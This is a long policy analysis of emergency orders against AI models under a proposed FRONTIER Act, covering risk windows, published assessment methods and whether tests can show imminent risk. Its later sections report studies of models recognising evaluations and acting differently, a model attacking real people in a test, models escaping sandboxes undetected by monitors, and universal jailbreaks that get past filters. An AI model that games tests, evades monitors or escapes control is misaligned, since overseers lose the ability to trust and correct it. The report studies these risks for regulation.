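A law could allow an emergency order against a distant danger if the danger was likely or severe enough. The FRONTIER Act requires independent verification organizations to weigh probability and severity in this way, but it does not apply that test to emergency orders. If Congress did apply it, officials would have to choose a period over which to measure the risk, and that choice could determine whether an order was justified.

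Suppose, for illustration, that the hospital model has a 0.5% chance each month of causing a catastrophe while the trick works. Nobody has measured this figure for a real model. The chance of getting through one month safely is then 99.5%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe over *t* months is 1 − 0.995^*t*. That is about 0.75% over 45 days (1.5 months) and about 3% over six months.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, including a value for the lives lost. Multiplying this cost by the probability gives an expected loss of about $750 million over 45 days and $3 billion over six months. Halting the model for 45 days while the company repairs the filters costs the company and its customers $1.5 billion, or $1 billion a month.

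Two officials who agree on every fact about the model will decide differently if one counts only the losses expected in the next 45 days and the other counts those expected over six months. The first will leave the model running, because a pause costs twice as much as the expected loss. The second will halt it, because the expected loss is twice the cost of the pause.

The table shows the expected loss for catastrophes of different sizes, and whether it exceeds the $1.5 billion cost of the pause.

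| Cost of the catastrophe | Expected loss over 45 days | Expected loss over six months |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $75 million: keep running | $300 million: keep running |
| $100 billion | $750 million: keep running | $3 billion: halt |
| $1 trillion | $7.5 billion: halt | $30 billion: halt |

The window changes the result only in the middle row. The smallest catastrophe does not justify the pause over either window, and the largest justifies it over both.

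The longer window is correct only if a 45-day pause prevents six months of danger. That would be true if the company did not intend to repair the filters until the government made it. But if the company would repair them in six weeks anyway, with the model still on sale, the pause prevents only six weeks of danger and is not worthwhile. With these numbers, the pause becomes worthwhile if the flaw would otherwise last slightly more than three months.

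The pause must also achieve something. If the company cannot repair the filters and the model must stay off the market for all six months, the cost rises to $6 billion, twice the expected loss. Amodei asked of the 2023 proposals what anyone would do with the extra time, and that question applies equally to an emergency order. A short order is much easier to justify when the company knows how to fix the problem.

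Assuming a constant 0.5% chance each month is a simplification. Amodei objects to treating disaster as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability, because developers can change the odds. Attackers can change them too. If the monthly chance doubled to 1% after three months, perhaps because the trick had spread, the six-month figure would rise from about 3% to 4.4%. The 45-day figure would stay the same, so an official who looked only that far ahead would miss the increase.

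The estimated chance of catastrophe may matter more than the length of the window. If one expert puts the monthly chance at 0.05%, the expected loss from a $100 billion catastrophe over six months is about $300 million, too little to justify the pause. If another expert puts it at 5%, the expected loss over 45 days is about $7.4 billion, easily enough to justify it. Each side in a lawsuit could find an expert whose estimate supported its case.

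Extreme severity causes a different problem. A one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, enough to justify halting a model at enormous cost. Nobody could reliably tell that chance from one in a billion, which would lower the expected toll to eight. An official could justify almost any order by imagining a worse disaster, so a law that used this calculation would probably need a minimum probability, or at least some concrete evidence of how the catastrophe could happen.

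Anthropic's draft includes only part of the comparison. According to Hashim, the court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. In the worked example, the draft would require the judge to consider the $1.5 billion cost of the pause, but not to weigh it against the $3 billion expected loss.

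The government would first have to show the judge that the risk was foreseeable, imminent and large enough to meet the draft's threshold. After that, the draft does not tell the judge to treat a risk that barely met the threshold differently from one a thousand times larger.

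## What do published risk-assessment methods do in law?

An agency can narrow disagreements between experts about a risk by publishing its assessment method before any dispute begins. The method might set out which tests officials will run, what they will assume where evidence is missing, and which results they will treat as dangerous. Companies can then predict the agency's decisions, and judges can check whether officials followed the method.

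A clause in the FRONTIER Act gives published methods a role in emergency orders. The section-by-section summary from Lori Trahan's office omits this clause.

### The steps in section 8(b)(2)

A final order requires a written finding by the Secretary of Commerce that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary "has published methods bearing on the finding", section 8(b)(2) requires the Secretary to prepare a technical assessment before making the finding. The assessment must apply those methods to the way the developer is building, releasing or using the model, and the Secretary must include it with the written finding.

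For example, if the Secretary had published a method for measuring how much a model helps novices grow a dangerous virus, officials could not issue a final order over a model's biology skills without using it. Officials must apply a published method if it is relevant to the finding, even if it does not answer the whole question. If the only published method measures the strength of a model's filters, they must apply it, even though the result cannot show whether an attack is close.

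The Secretary must apply the methods but does not have to accept the result. An assessment might rate the risk as low while the Secretary, who has seen intelligence about a gang, finds it imminent. The order could still be lawful if the written reasons explained the difference. If they did not, the assessment attached to the order would be the company's best evidence against it.

Congressional committees must receive any assessment within three days of an order. The public could probably read part of the assessment too, because the Secretary must publish final orders, redacted to protect trade secrets and safety.

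The Secretary can issue a provisional order without an assessment, halting a model first and applying the published methods later. But a final order can only follow a provisional order that is still in force, so officials have at most 45 days to complete the assessment. If the company requests a hearing on the day it receives the order, the Secretary must decide within 30 days, and the provisional order ends seven days after the decision. That reduces the total to 37 days, or fewer if the Secretary decides early. Each renewal of a final order needs a new finding, and therefore a new assessment.

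This timetable could leave the company arguing without the technical assessment, the most important document. The Secretary must hand over any assessment at the hearing, but officials may not have written one yet. The company might first see it attached to the final order, after the hearing, when it could only ask the Secretary to rescind the order or go to court.

A larger weakness is that section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any methods. The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to issue regulations on safety frameworks, IVOs and which changes to a model count as substantial, but it sets no deadline for methods. It also does not stop the Secretary from changing or withdrawing a method just before using the emergency power. The Secretary reports changes to Congress only twice a year, so a committee might read an assessment in March and learn in July that the method behind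 it was new.

### Developers' thresholds and IVOs' plans

The bill also relies on methods that companies and their assessors write. These methods answer different questions.

| Who writes the method | What it is meant to determine | Government control | Role in an emergency order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary of Commerce | Whether a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary decides whether to publish one | Officials must apply it before making a finding |
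| Large frontier developer, in its safety framework | Whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk | The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements | None, though the results could be evidence |
| IVO, in its licence application | Whether a very large developer has reduced the risk enough for the benefits to outweigh it | The Under Secretary approves the plan and can revoke the licence | The IVO's conclusion can lead to a referral |

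A model that can help a novice make a virus might cross its developer's threshold and still satisfy the IVO, because its filters work well and it is very useful to hospitals. The two results can differ without either the developer or the IVO having made a mistake.

Developers choose their own thresholds, and a company that has crossed a clear one will struggle to tell a judge that the risk is not material. This gives developers a reason to choose vague or high thresholds. California's SB 53 can do little about this, according to Bullock. xAI complies with the law by publishing a "barebones" framework that describes its practices in general terms. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements could force such a company to be more specific. A developer that materially changed its framework would also have to publish a justification within 30 days.

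An IVO has less freedom. Its licence application must describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use, the qualifications of its staff, and how it will keep up with changes in the technology. The Under Secretary must find every element of this plan adequate before granting a licence, and must revoke the licence if the methods become obsolete. The IVO's reports, which the developer publishes in redacted form, must describe the methods it used.

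The yearly audit of large developers must follow "generally accepted" auditing approaches and methods. Bullock criticized similar words in Illinois's law as too vague to guarantee that audits work. Because the company pays the auditor, he expects auditors to compete by causing companies the least trouble. Developers in the bottom tier need neither a framework nor an audit, so the Secretary's methods, if they existed, would be the only ones of the three that applied to them.

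Section 8(b)(2) mentions only methods published by the Secretary, and the bill treats the Secretary and the Under Secretary as different officials. A developer could argue that the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for IVO assessments count too, since both officials work in the same department. The Secretary could answer that Congress knew the difference between the two titles.

### Anthropic's draft bill

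Anthropic's draft would give official methods a much smaller role. According to Hashim, it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a "safe" model, and evaluators could certify themselves. Since the draft would also preempt many state laws, only Congress could tighten the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law displacing state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can evolve.

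The Commerce Department could presumably still publish a description of how it tests models. But the draft requires the court to decide every question without deference to the department or the evaluators, so the judge could treat the description like any other expert evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a judge would have to consider whether the Secretary had applied the published method.

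After the leak, Anthony Cimino of Anthropic said the company would make clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators (statement in Mowshowitz). This would let someone raise those standards without returning to Congress, but it would not give the Commerce Department a method for deciding when to ask a court to block a model.

### How a published method changes a lawsuit

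The FRONTIER Act lets a court set aside a final order that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and judges applying that test mainly check the agency's reasoning. A published method lets a company challenging an order point to a particular step that officials skipped or a result they ignored, instead of having to attack the reasoning as a whole.

In *INS v. Yang* (1996), a deportation case, the Supreme Court said that an agency that announces a general policy for using its discretion may lose in court if it departs from the policy irrationally, but that it may openly change the policy. *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) concerned a regulator that had begun to penalize isolated swear words in live broadcasts. The Court held that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one.

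Suppose the Secretary's method requires officials to test each model with its filters on. If they never run the test, the final order breaches section 8(b)(2), and the company hardly needs to argue that the order is irrational. If the model passes and the Secretary halts it without explaining why, the company can call the order arbitrary. But the Secretary could publish a new method that tests models with their filters off, explaining that attackers have recently got past several companies' filters. A judge would probably accept that, although a change made the day before an order would look aimed at one company.

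A published method can also help the government defend its decisions. When the Drug Enforcement Administration closed the pharmacy in Oak Hill, the judge refused to rely on an "unquantified" risk. A Secretary who had measured the risk by a method published months earlier could answer that objection more easily. Measuring other companies' models the same way would also help the Secretary rebut an accusation of punishing a critic.

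### A comparison with EPA's cancer guidelines

The Environmental Protection Agency first published guidelines on cancer risk in 1976. The current version, *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005), addresses the problem of estimating risk at doses nobody has tested. Laboratories give animals large doses so that tumours appear in a small group, but people usually encounter much smaller doses, at which the extra cancers may be too rare to detect.

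Under the guidelines, analysts who do not know how a chemical causes cancer should generally draw a straight line from the tested doses down to zero, which assigns some risk to every dose. If there is good evidence that small doses cause no cancer, they can instead divide a tested dose by safety factors and treat anything below the result as acceptable.

The choice can determine the outcome of the case. Suppose a daily dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight causes extra tumours in 10% of animals, and people take in 0.001 milligrams per kilogram.

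- On the straight line, the risk per milligram is 0.1 ÷ 10 = 0.01. The risk to each person is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which means about ten extra cancers in a city of a million people.
- With a combined safety factor of 1,000, the acceptable dose is 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.01 milligrams per kilogram. People take in a tenth of that, so the analysts would not expect any extra cancers.

Both calculations use the same experiment and the same exposure. Without guidelines, an official could choose the first to justify banning the chemical or the second to justify leaving it alone. The guidelines do not formally bind EPA, but an analyst who departs from them must explain why.

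A dispute over chloroform, which forms when utilities disinfect water with chlorine, shows how published scientific work can bind an agency in practice. EPA normally set a health goal of zero for chemicals that cause cancer. In 1996 it proposed new guidelines that gave more weight to evidence of a safe dose. In March 1998 it concluded that chloroform probably had one and suggested a goal of 300 parts per billion. But that December it kept the goal at zero because it wanted to consult its scientific advisers further.

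In *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2000), the D.C. Circuit struck down the zero goal. The drinking water law required EPA to use the best available science, and EPA had already said publicly what it thought the science showed. The judges relied on the statute, not the guidelines. But because EPA had published its analysis, the industry didn't have to win a scientific argument against the agency. EPA later set the goal at 70 parts per billion.

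For AI, the most useful thing to copy would be a default assumption like the straight line. The Secretary's method could require officials to assume that a model's filters fail if nobody can measure how well they resist a determined attacker. Developers would then have a reason to collect evidence that their filters work. Without a default, the Secretary would have to choose an assumption during an emergency, when the choice could decide whether a particular company's model stayed on the market.

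### Outdated methods, gamed tests and no methods at all

EPA took nine years to turn its 1996 proposal into final guidelines. A method for frontier models would be out of date long before that. Tests written for chatbots that answer single questions may miss what an agent can do over several days. An IVO with obsolete methods loses its licence, but the bill has no similar rule for the Secretary's methods. Officials would have to keep applying an old method until the Secretary withdrew it, and the developer of a dangerous model that passed the old test could cite the result in court.

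It is unclear how quickly the Secretary could replace a method. Regulations under the bill must go through notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposal and considers the public's responses. But the bill does not specify whether a method is a regulation, so the Secretary might be able to issue a new method as guidance within days.

However, updating standards quickly can leave them more open to outside influence. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examines a similar problem in OpenAI's June proposal for a federal framework. She warns that a body which keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence by "the most technically capable party before it", which in AI usually means the companies. Public consultation makes that influence easier to see and resist, but slows revision. One compromise would be to consult on the assumptions and the level of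 risk that counts as too high, and let officials update individual tests quickly.

Developers may also learn to pass a published test without making their models safer. *Congress moves at tech pace* argues that training against detected misbehaviour "mostly selects for quieter misbehavior". If a method counts how often a model breaks its instructions in a known test, a developer can train the model until the count falls. The model may have become more obedient, or it may now break instructions in ways the test does not detect. The second outcome is possible even if the developer is honestly trying to fix the problem.

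Officials could publish the kinds of test they use and the results that count as dangerous, but keep the actual tasks secret. They would have to keep tasks about biological weapons secret anyway, because a good set of test questions could help an attacker. An emergency order might end that secrecy, because at a hearing the Secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order, which would probably include the tasks. Officials would then need new tasks before they tested that company again.

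A method is less useful if it is out of date or can be gamed, but the Secretary can also avoid having one at all. Publishing a method creates a duty to apply it and gives companies a new way to challenge orders, while the bill has no penalty for not publishing. A Secretary who wanted to use the power freely would have a reason not to publish, and so would one who thought the subject unimportant. In July, Bullock noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

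A Secretary without a published method would still have to justify each finding with facts and reasons, and might find it harder to persuade a judge that the decision was consistent with earlier ones. This gives the Secretary some incentive to publish a method, mainly if they expect to issue several orders.

### What CAISI has published

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a division of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the most likely source of a first method. It began in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The June discussion draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year and put it in charge of the auditing system. The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI and gives that work to the Under Secretary.

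Its closest approach to a general method is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a July 2024 draft revised in January 2025. The guidance advises developers to identify who might misuse a model and how, measure the relevant abilities, and decide before release whether the safeguards are good enough. It also recommends estimating how much a model adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools, which would help determine whether assistance is publicly available under the bill. The revised draft has appendices on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological misuse. But the guidance is voluntary and lets each company decide how much risk to accept, so it would not give the Secretary a risk threshold for acting.

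In January 2026 CAISI published another draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on how to choose, run and report standardized tests. Following it would make different laboratories' scores easier to compare, but it does not define a dangerous score.

CAISI has also published reports on particular models. In late 2024, CAISI and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 for skills in biology, cyberattacks and software development. In September 2025, CAISI compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on 19 benchmarks. The reports give enough detail for officials to reuse some of the tests, although the models are now far behind the frontier.

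It is uncertain whether any of this would trigger section 8(b)(2). A developer could argue that publications from a division of the Commerce Department count as the Secretary's own, and that a guide to measuring misuse is relevant to a finding about weapons. The Secretary could reply that the publications are voluntary technical advice that was not written for emergency orders. The simplest solution would be for the Secretary to formally adopt some of them and add what is missing.

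Khan found that in June 2026 even cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities had no agreed evaluation methods, and neither did loss of control or AI systems that improve themselves. She expects developing these methods to take several years, but the emergency power would be available as soon as the FRONTIER Act became law. None of the CAISI documents described here explains how to decide whether a risk is "present or impending", so the Secretary would have to create a method for that from scratch.

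Some of the best methods may never count as published. Bullock reports that a White House executive order called for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models' offensive cyber abilities before release. If the agency kept its methods secret, the Secretary could base a finding on its results without having to prepare a technical assessment under section 8(b)(2).

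## Can present tests show that a model's risk is imminent?

To find that a model's risk is imminent, the Secretary of Commerce would want to know what the model can do, whether its safeguards hold, who would misuse it and how soon. Tests measure a model's abilities fairly well, but only partly measure the strength of its safeguards. They show very little about who would misuse it or when, because that depends on people outside the laboratory. Tests are therefore much more useful to a Secretary who reads "imminent" as covering any existing risk than to one who must show that an attack is near.

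An escape is slightly different because the danger depends on what the model would do by itself. Testers can study that directly, but the model may behave differently if the situation looks like a test.

### From a test score to a legal finding

Suppose a new model outscores virologists on written questions about failed experiments, and the Secretary wants to halt it because it could help someone make a dangerous virus. The table breaks the Secretary's argument into steps.

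| Step in the argument | Does the score support it? | What other evidence would help? |
|---|---|---|
| The model can solve hard written problems about viruses | Yes | None needed |
| It would help a novice in a real laboratory | No | A trial with novices |
| The novice could make a dangerous virus from start to finish | No | A trial of the whole process, which would be too dangerous to run |
| The model on sale would give this help despite its filters | No | Attempts by experts to get past the filters |
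| Someone who wants to kill people would try | No | Intelligence, or the developer's records of use |
| The attack would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | No | Forecasts of how the virus would spread |
| The risk is "present or impending" | No | On the literal reading, the steps above; if harm must be near, signs of an approaching attack |

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and to the leading AI models of the time with safety filters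 off. The other 76 had only the internet.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and got further through most of the procedures. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

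The trial is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. It also tested mid-2025 models, such as Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, which are far behind those on sale in December 2026. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not work as a worst-case estimate.

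Even a large effect would not have shown that novices could make a weapon. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, some tasks were easier than the real work, and the virus they tried to make does not cause disease.

Even with an exact figure for how much a model helps, the Secretary could not work out the chance of an attack. That chance also depends on how many people try, which the trial cannot measure. Suppose ten people a year try to make a dangerous virus, and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding without AI. A model that multiplies this chance by 1.4 adds 0.004 successes a year, or one every 250 years. If 1,000 people try each year, the same model adds one every two and a half years.

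Developers sometimes have evidence about whether a model's risk is imminent. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic said it blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. This evidence came from watching how people used the model, and no test before release could have produced it.

### Whether the filters hold

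Experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, test models' safeguards by looking for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. According to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. However, every system they tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

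These figures measure how much work a skilled attacker must do. They don't show how soon a criminal will succeed, since a criminal may have months to spare or copy a trick someone else has published.

Safeguards can differ between two products that use the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and organizations must apply for access. A test of the underlying model's abilities would give the same result for both products. To judge the risk, the Secretary would also have to test Fable's filters and check how carefully Anthropic vets the organizations that use Mythos.

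### How developers set capability thresholds

Developers rarely try to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Many instead set capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would call for stronger safeguards. To set a threshold, a developer works out how a catastrophe could happen, identifies what currently prevents it, and describes the abilities a model would need to remove that obstacle. The developer then chooses tests that should show whether a model has reached the threshold.

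Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with those models, a model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

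In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the results. Teams used the model on two research problems, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to exaggerate how new its ideas were.

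Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants to know what result would have crossed the threshold. He expects a future model to bring a step change, perhaps because someone finds a way around the current models' weaknesses. He is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

His doubt matters for an emergency power, because steadily rising scores give warning only if the danger also rises steadily. If one model scores 3 for feasibility and the next scores 8, the developer will learn about the danger only when it tests the new model, which thieves could already steal. If the improvement comes from a new way of using a model already on sale, customers may learn about it before the developer does.

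CB-2 may also be the wrong threshold for the Secretary to watch. A known weapon can kill more than 50 people, so a model that has reached only CB-1 could still pose a catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act if its safeguards are weak. Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2 therefore does not settle whether the model poses such a risk.

People can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A few days later, Anthropic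 decided that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger its threshold for automated AI research, and Mowshowitz objected.

Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

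### Why safety cases seldom give a number

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its author starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. The argument might be that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, or that the model would not try to cause one. A good safety case lets a critic find the exact step that seems weak.

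Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much the same structure. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims. One is that severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Four smaller claims support it, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how Anthropic trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. The wording of these four claims is weaker, only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

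Four moderately reassuring pieces of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion if they are independent. But if models have learned to hide bad behaviour from testers, several pieces of evidence could be wrong for the same reason, and all four together would be little more reassuring than one. Nobody knows how to measure how much the pieces depend on each other, which makes it hard to calculate an overall probability.

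Verbal risk ratings are hard to use in a legal finding. After incidents in which its models behaved badly during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". One official might take "low" to mean a one in 1,000 chance, and another one in 20. A court would probably find a one in 20 chance of catastrophe material, but might not find a one in 1,000 chance material.

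A safety case seldom gives a date either, because it describes a system under particular conditions. It might conclude that a model is safe enough while its weights remain secure, without predicting when someone will steal them. The *Risk Report* also lists ways its own conclusions could fail. Models' abilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and models might detect tests more often than Anthropic believes.

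### Models that suspect they are in a test

In 96% of episodes in one of AISI's tests before the release of Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the institute's December report. The figure does not show how often the model believed it was being evaluated, or how often considering this changed its behaviour.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to examine transcripts of its behavioural tests. The model's awareness of the test appeared to influence a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a regulator cannot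 correct the test results for this effect.

Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models can recognize the test. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model would attack outside computers if it had the opportunity. They run tests that every harmless model would pass and 90% of dangerous models would fail. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1%. But if most dangerous models recognize the tests and behave well, only 20% of them might fail, and a pass would then reduce the chance only to about 8%.

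A model's belief that it is being tested weakens a bad result less than a good one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an AISI test in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. When the researchers replayed the situation, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation.

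It is therefore harder for a developer to show that its model is safe than for an official to show that it is dangerous. Who bears the burden of proof matters more when most of the evidence is passed tests.

Developers also rely on monitors, often other AI models, to check an agent's actions and read its written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In one AISI experiment, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The monitor could see the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

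The 45% figure excludes the 64% of episodes in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Across all episodes, it escaped unnoticed about 16% of the time. The 45% figure is a better guide to what the model can do, while the 16% figure better reflects what it did when told to escape. Both come from a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so neither gives the chance that the released model will escape. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated series of actions.

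### How fast capabilities double

A regulator who cannot predict when an attack will happen might still try to predict when models will become capable of one. METR's main measure for such forecasts is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with answers that a computer can check.

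At that rate, the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year. During a 45-day provisional order, the time horizon of the best models on the market would grow by about a third, although the halted model would not improve. An accurate assessment of one model can therefore soon become a poor guide to its successors.

Suppose officials believe that a model with a 200-hour horizon could carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack by itself. Going from 27 hours to 200 takes log₂(200 ÷ 27), or about 2.9 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, models would reach 200 hours in a little over ten months.

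That date depends heavily on the starting figure. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. In the example, an error of that size would move the date by more than four months either way, so models could reach 200 hours in anywhere from six to fifteen months.

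The tasks' difficulty for AI also does not rise evenly with the time they take people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely changes between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the two-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises almost regularly with task length. This gives some support to extrapolating from longer tasks, but nobody can yet check whether the pattern holds for tasks much longer than METR's.

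It is also unclear how well these tasks represent an attack. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model that writes excellent code might similarly choose a bad target. But a criminal can supply the judgment the model lacks, and a 50% success rate is enough for someone who can try again.

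Even a perfect forecast would give only the date when a model could carry out an attack. If the law requires harm to be near, the Secretary still has to show that an attack is likely soon, either by someone using the model or by the model on its own.

### Attempts to calculate the risk

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot attempt to turn scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, into probabilities. The researchers told experts which challenges a model could solve and asked how likely an attacker with its help would be to succeed at particular steps of an attack. In one example, an expert who learns that a model can solve a challenge called "Unbreakable" raises their estimate of the chance of successfully creating malware by 5%. The researchers thought the method was promising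 but needed improvement.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes this further, and a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method. The researchers first divide several kinds of cyberattack into stages and estimate the risk from each kind without AI. Human experts then estimate how a model with given test scores would change each part of the calculation. Language models make the same estimates separately, which would save much time if their estimates proved reliable. The researchers combine the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of how each probability depends on others, and sample from it to see how uncertain the total risk is.

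The method estimates how much AI increases expected harm and shows which parts of an attack account for the increase. That would help a regulator decide which dangers to test for first. But the estimate does not match the legal threshold, because expected harm adds together attacks of every size. If AI helps criminals carry out 10,000 more attacks a year that cost $500,000 each, annual losses rise by $5 billion, but no single incident comes near $1 billion. A risk model built for emergency orders would have to estimate the chance of one very large attack, for which there is much less past data.

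This kind of calculation could also give a time frame. Suppose 20 groups can use a model for a billion-dollar attack, each tries once every two years, and 1% of attempts succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is 20 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year. If attacks occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one within *t* years is 1 − e^(−0.1*t*), which is about 1.2% over 45 days and 9.5% over a year.

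These numbers are much less certain than they look. If each of the three estimates could be three times too high or too low, the chance over 45 days could be anywhere from 0.05% to 28%. The extremes require all three estimates to be wrong in the same direction, which can happen if the same experts made all three and are generally too worried or too relaxed. Better tests would mainly improve the estimate of how often attempts succeed. The Secretary would have to rely on intelligence agencies, the police and the developer's records of suspicious use to learn how many groups there are and how often they try.

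## Who decides, on what evidence, and who can overturn it?

When estimates of a risk range from 0.05% to 28%, whether the government can act depends heavily on whom it must convince and how firmly. An official who needs only a reasonable belief that a risk is imminent can act on weak evidence, while one who must first persuade a sceptical judge may fail with much better evidence, even if the law defines "imminent" the same way.

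Suppose the Commerce Department hears that a gang is using a model to prepare an attack on hospitals, and thinks the tip is 40% likely to be true. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could probably halt the model that day. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the department would have to go to court first, and judges in civil cases ordinarily require disputed facts to be shown to be more likely true than not. The department could argue that a 40% chance of an attack is itself an imminent risk, but the judge could disagree.

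### A FRONTIER Act order, day by day

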